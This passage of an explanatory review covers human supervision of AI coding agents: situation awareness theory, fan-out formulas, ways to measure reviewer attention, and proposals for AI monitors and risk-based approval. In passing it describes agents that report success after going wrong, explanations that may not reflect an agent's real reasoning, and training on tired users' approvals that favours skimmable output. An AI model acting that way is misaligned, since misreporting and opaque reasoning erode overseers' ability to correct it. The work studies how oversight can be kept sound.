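The frameworks also don't explain why she might approve work she doubts. Respondents who more readily admitted approving code they did not fully understand also felt more pressure to keep up with others, though the link was weak (0.21). A better display may not slow her down if her manager counts finished changes.

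Finally, the analysis assumed a typical developer, who may not exist. Wu's team asked respondents how much autonomy they gave agents in 11 kinds of work, from planning to testing. Differences between developers explained about 28% of the variation in their answers, while the kind of work explained about 2%. A colleague with the same agent and job might have watched it all afternoon or never looked at it. The analyst would therefore need to go through the timeline and the questions with several developers before changing the interface for all of them.

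## Where do the frameworks fall short for agents that are open-ended, fast and numerous?

If the online shop's developer goes from using one agent for an afternoon to using six, some of them overnight, several assumptions behind the frameworks begin to fail. Situation awareness theory assumes that she can roughly predict what a machine will do, that she has few enough machines to attend to, and that researchers can test what she knows while she works. Theories of shared awareness also assume that the machine has a picture of the situation to share.

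### Predicting an agent that plans for itself

Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming* that shared awareness becomes unstable when one team member is an AI agent. The agent chooses and revises its steps as it works, as the shop's agent did when it decided to rename a database column. It generates explanations and code that may seem right without being based on evidence. How it makes decisions can also change between jobs, because the supplier updates the model, somebody changes the agent's permissions or the agent builds up a memory of earlier work. The user may not know about these changes.

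In the usual account of team situation awareness, surprises do little lasting harm because teammates compare what they expected with what happened, correct their mental models and gradually come to agree. Lou and colleagues doubt that this always works with agents. An agent that misreads an instruction builds on the mistake, and each later step looks reasonable given the one before. If the shop's agent decides at 13:05 that the 30-day delay covers saved cards, its code, tests and summary will all agree by 15:40. A developer who checks them against each other will become more confident in the error. She may share the agent's understanding of the task while losing track of how it decides what to do. Lou and colleagues call this oversight decoupling.

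The paper keeps Endsley's three levels and applies them to the agent as well as the person, but changes what the person has to be aware of. She has to notice that the agent has changed course (level 1), understand how it has divided up the job (level 2), and anticipate its later steps and the priorities behind them (level 3). The paper introduces the term "projection congruence" for the degree to which the person and the agent expect similar futures and give competing goals similar weight. For example, if the developer puts protecting card details first and the agent puts the 16:00 release first, they could agree on every fact and still expect different next steps.

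The same four researchers were more optimistic a year earlier. In *Unraveling Human–AI Teaming*, Lou, Lu and colleagues (2025) extended the theory with role specification, which gives each member a clear job, and role fluidity, which lets members change jobs as conditions change. They expected continuous feedback to keep shared awareness up to date and worried that people were underusing AI by treating it as a static tool. In the 2026 paper, they leave open whether feedback helps.

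The commentary reports no experiment, so it does not show whether feedback helps developers predict what an agent will do. Researchers could test this by asking developers every few days to predict an agent's next steps, then running the agent to check. If feedback works, the predictions should improve over time and recover after each update.

The argument is also weaker than it may seem, because a supervisor seldom needs to predict every step. A manager can supervise an employee without being able to predict their sentences. The developer mainly needs to know the worst an agent can do, and limits on its access can determine this in advance. Projection fails most badly for agents with broad access and few fixed limits.

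### How many agents can one person serve?

Situation awareness theory treats attention as limited but does not specify how many machines one person can attend to. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, call this number "fan-out" and give a formula that derives it from two durations. Neglect time (*NT*) is how long a robot works acceptably without attention. Interaction time (*IT*) is how long the person then needs to get it working well again.

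One cycle lasts *NT* + *IT* minutes and takes up *IT* minutes of the person's time. Each robot therefore uses the fraction *IT* / (*NT* + *IT*) of the person's attention. Fan-out (*FO*) is the number of such fractions that fit into one person's time:

*FO* = (*NT* + *IT*) / *IT* = *NT* / *IT* + 1

Suppose each of the developer's agents can work for 30 minutes and then needs her attention for 5. Her fan-out is 30/5 + 1 = 7. She attends to the first agent from minute 0 to minute 5 and the seventh from minute 30 to minute 35, when the first needs her again.

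This leaves the developer no spare time. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites earlier studies in which operators performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. Even five agents would keep her busy for 25 minutes in every 35, or 71%.

Cummings and Mitchell, who studied the control of drones, also pointed out that a machine in trouble often has to wait. The operator may be dealing with another one, or may not have noticed the problem because of lost situation awareness. They added this waiting time (*WT*) to the formula:

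*FO* = *NT* / (*IT* + *WT*) + 1

With 5 minutes of waiting, the developer's fan-out falls to 30/(5 + 5) + 1 = 4. The formula treats waiting as time she spends, which is reasonable if she is idle because she has not noticed the problem. But if an agent is waiting in a queue, she is busy with another agent, and the formula counts those minutes twice. Four is therefore a conservative estimate when most of the waiting comes from queues.

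In one experiment, most of the waiting time came from lost awareness. Twelve people each supervised four simulated drones on bombing missions, with one of four kinds of computer support. The software recorded lost awareness whenever a drone needed help and the operator was doing nothing. These waits averaged 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds for waits in a queue. Including waiting time lowered the predicted fan-out, the number of drones one operator can control, by 36% to 67%, depending on the support. The drop was 36% even when the computer armed and fired the weapons itself unless the operator objected within 30 seconds.

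Operators who received the computer's suggestions for spreading out busy periods became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and lost track of the drones. Only three people used each of the four kinds of support, so the differences between the kinds are uncertain.

Other studies suggest that the basic formula overestimates how many agents one person can manage. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, found that users redirected robots early when they saw trouble ahead or did not trust them. Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Fan-Out Revisited*, therefore separate how long a robot can work alone from how long the person thinks it can. In their study, the two most common older models both overestimated fan-out. If the developer trusts her agents to work alone for only 15 of the 30 minutes, she can manage 15/5 + 1 = 4 of them.

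Olsen and Wood's own formula leaves out the "+ 1". It divides the time a robot is active by the interaction time, which gives 30/5 = 6 for the developer. Six is the average number of agents working at any moment when she handles seven and each stops while she deals with it. If the agents kept working while she dealt with them, both formulas would give seven.

Interaction time also grows with the number of machines, because the person has to choose which one to help and remember what it was doing. If each additional agent added half a minute to every interaction, the developer could serve five agents instead of seven.

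The formula fits coding agents badly for further reasons:

- Their run times vary. Agents that take anything from 5 to 55 minutes may average 30, but several will sometimes finish together and wait.
- The end of a run is not the end of neglect time. An agent may go wrong after 4 minutes, work on for another 26 and report success. Its neglect time was 4 minutes, which gives a fan-out of 4/5 + 1 = 1.8, so the developer could not properly supervise even two such agents.
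- Longer runs produce more work to check. If agents ran for 60 minutes and needed 10 minutes of review, fan-out would still be 7.
- The formula assumes that the machines are independent. If one agent renames a database column that the other five use, all of them may need help at once.

*ParallelPilot* (2026), a study of people running several coding agents in parallel, measures how many agents they ran at once and how many they felt comfortable supervising. Researchers also need to count the mistakes people miss as they add agents, because someone may feel comfortable supervising eight agents and still miss most of their mistakes.

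### Measuring awareness when the work takes hours

Endsley's freeze test, SAGAT, suits a controller who watches traffic continuously. A developer whose agent runs for four hours may spend most of that time on other work. If an experimenter stops her at a random moment and asks what the agent is doing, "I don't know" may be a good answer, because she planned to look at it later. It matters more whether she can form an accurate picture when she returns and reads the logs, which SAGAT would hide from her.

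SPAM avoids this problem by leaving the displays on and timing the answers. But a long delay before the supervisor accepts a question may only mean that she was away from her desk rather than busy. A four-hour job also allows only a few questions.

An analyst could instead ask the questions when the user returns. The user would study the agent's work until she said she was ready to decide, and the analyst would then ask her what had changed, what remained unfinished and what the agent would do next. This would measure both how long she took to catch up and how accurately she understood the work. Cummings and Mitchell wanted to measure how long drone operators took to catch up, but their software recorded only mouse clicks and the times of events, so they could not separate that time from the time spent solving the problem.

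The other option is to monitor how people behave during ordinary work. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, suggest several signs that a reviewer's attention is fading. Reviews may get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or reviewers may disagree with the agent less often or stop asking for more information when the stakes rise.

Each of these signs could also mean that the agent has improved. If the developer's reviews shrink from 12 minutes to 4, testers can plant errors and see how many she catches, which helps show whether she is still reading carefully. They need to plant many errors, because if she catches 8 of 10, the 95% confidence interval for her true detection rate runs from about 44% to 97%.

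A missed error does not show why the reviewer missed it. She may not have known about it, or she may have run out of time or decided it did not matter. Calling every miss a loss of awareness would repeat the circular reasoning that critics found in accident reports, so the analyst should ask her what she believed when she approved the work. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that monitoring reviewers is workplace surveillance, and that people may change their behavior to score well on the measure. For example, a reviewer whose manager rewards long reviews can leave the window open without reading.

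### Can a language model hold its share of the awareness?

The machine will have to keep track of more if the person cannot keep track of everything. In *Governing the Transition to Action*, Hildebrandt (2026) sets out ten requirements for "artificial situation awareness", his term for functions that engineers can build and check. He derives the requirements from Endsley's levels, distributed awareness, Chen's transparency model and research on levels of automation, and applies them to a planned system that advises air traffic controllers in a simulation.

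| Requirement | What the system must do | What he says about achieving it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Real-time perception | Keep a current record of aircraft and weather | The design includes components for it |
| 2. Structured comprehension | Combine the data using the rules of air traffic control | The design includes components for it |
| 3. Projection | Predict conflicts and when they will happen | The design includes components for it |
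| 4. Temporal depth | Keep a history that covers seconds to weeks | The design includes a database for it |
| 5. Transparency | Let the controller inspect its current state | The workflow software provides this |
| 6. Operator state modelling | Estimate the controller's workload, attention and trust | Real operations may need biometric sensors |
| 7. Auditability | Record the data and steps behind each output | The workflow software provides this |
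| 8. Governed activation | Follow explicit rules on when to inform, recommend or act | It depends on self-monitoring |
| 9. Inter-agent coherence | Find and resolve disagreements between its agents | The design partly achieves it |
| 10. Self-monitoring | Judge how reliable its own output is | This is the hardest requirement |

In Hildebrandt's example, a pilot turns left to avoid bad weather. One agent has already detected that the aircraft is converging with another. Other agents look up the separation rule and how controllers resolved similar cases, and a supervisor agent checks that the assessments are consistent. With four to five minutes left, the system gives the controller an urgent recommendation. It never sends commands to operational systems, because the controller is legally responsible for keeping the aircraft apart.

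Hildebrandt rates three ways of building such a system against ten requirements. A language model used alone gets "not supported" on eight and "minimal" on two. A model that retrieves documents gets "partial" on four and "not supported" on six. A group of agents that share a structured database of rules and events gets "supported" on all ten.

These ratings concern what each design could do in principle. Hildebrandt says he has not validated the requirements and the next step is to build and evaluate a prototype. He also doubts whether current technology can meet requirements 6 and 10, so "supported" is too generous for those two. The transparency rating also needs qualifying, because the agents' written reasons may not reflect their actual reasoning.

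The weaker version of the assumption still holds, since a machine can keep an up-to-date record of a situation that a person can check. It is harder to build a machine that can detect when its record is unreliable, or whether the person has understood it. To judge its own confidence, the system needs feedback on how often it was right, which requires correct answers that are available in a simulator but often not in real work.

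Agents can also be too slow. Those that call models, query databases and check one another may produce correct advice too late to use. Hildebrandt borrows Hollnagel's idea that people accept less thorough control when time is short. He proposes that the system do the same, for example by using prepared responses or shorter chains of reasoning.

### Does agent design weaken the people it relies on?

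Mitchell and colleagues argue that current ways of building and using AI agents weaken the human oversight that the agents need. A user has to pursue her own goal while approving the agent's actions, judging its output and foreseeing the consequences. The agent produces plans, reasoning and commands faster than she can read them. Repeated requests for permission lead to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. Over time, they also lose the skills and critical judgement that oversight requires.

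Bainbridge's argument about automation also applies to agents, but Mitchell and colleagues add a feedback loop. Companies often train and evaluate AI systems using signals from users, such as approvals. A tired user may approve work just because it reads smoothly. If developers treat those approvals as evidence of good work, training may favour confident summaries and simple plans that are easy to skim. Users would then check even less, making their approvals an even worse guide to quality.

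The position paper describes the loop as a possibility. The loop would occur only if companies trained on approvals without checking whether users had examined the work. A test could build on one of the paper's proposals to track whether an agent's output becomes easier to skim as its users show more signs of fatigue.

The evidence for the links before the loop varies in strength. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed took shortcuts when reviewing agents' code. But much of the evidence for lost skill comes from people who used AI to do a task, while the paper's slogan is about people who supervise AI. The slogan also claims more than the out-of-the-loop research supports, since experienced nuclear operators in that research did not show the expected loss of awareness.

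One of the three objections Mitchell and colleagues answer is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, often in the middle of a plan the user has to keep in mind. The workload does differ, but this does not show that people cannot learn to manage it.

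They partly accept the objection that better displays will solve the problem, but note that explanations can also make people trust an agent when they should not, and that no display removes the tiredness of a long session. They therefore also want employers to schedule breaks, rotate staff and have people regularly do the work without AI. Scheduled breaks do not depend on a tired person noticing that she is tired.

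The remaining objection is that AI systems will become so well aligned with human wishes that oversight becomes unnecessary. One reply is that laws and safety frameworks require oversight now, and that training on people's preferences cannot replace it if people prefer fluent answers to careful ones. This reply makes no claim about how reliable future systems will be, so it is strongest for agents in use today.

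### Giving the supervisor less to track

Other responses reduce how much human attention the work requires. One is to have AI do some of the monitoring. Mitchell and colleagues suggest "guardian agents" that would notice when a person's oversight is weakening, and automated checks of anything that requires no judgement. A second AI system could also review the first one's work. If the two systems each miss 20% of faults, and their misses are independent, together they miss 4%. If they miss the same faults, they still miss 20%. Hildebrandt raises the related concern that his agents' errors are likely to be correlated if they all run on the same model, and suggests that safety-critical systems may need different models.

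Another response is to let agents act freely where somebody can undo the result. The developer then does not need to predict what an agent will do, as long as she notices a mistake in time. But undoing a mistake gets harder as other people build on the work, and some actions, such as sending an advertising email, cannot be undone.

The third response is to reserve the person's checks for the riskiest actions. In Hildebrandt's design, the rules for how far the system may go depend partly on how severe the situation is and whether the consequences are reversible. Lou and colleagues want agents to ask for new authorisation before they extend a plan beyond its original scope, commit resources irreversibly or hand work to outside tools. If the developer's six agents each ask permission ten times an hour, she gets one request a minute and can hardly read any of them. If software lets the harmless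 actions through and leaves her three requests an hour, she can spend five minutes on each.

The software would then have to recognise which actions are harmless. A rule that checked only whether the data was live would have allowed the column change in the shop's test database without asking her, so the rule also has to check who else uses the database.
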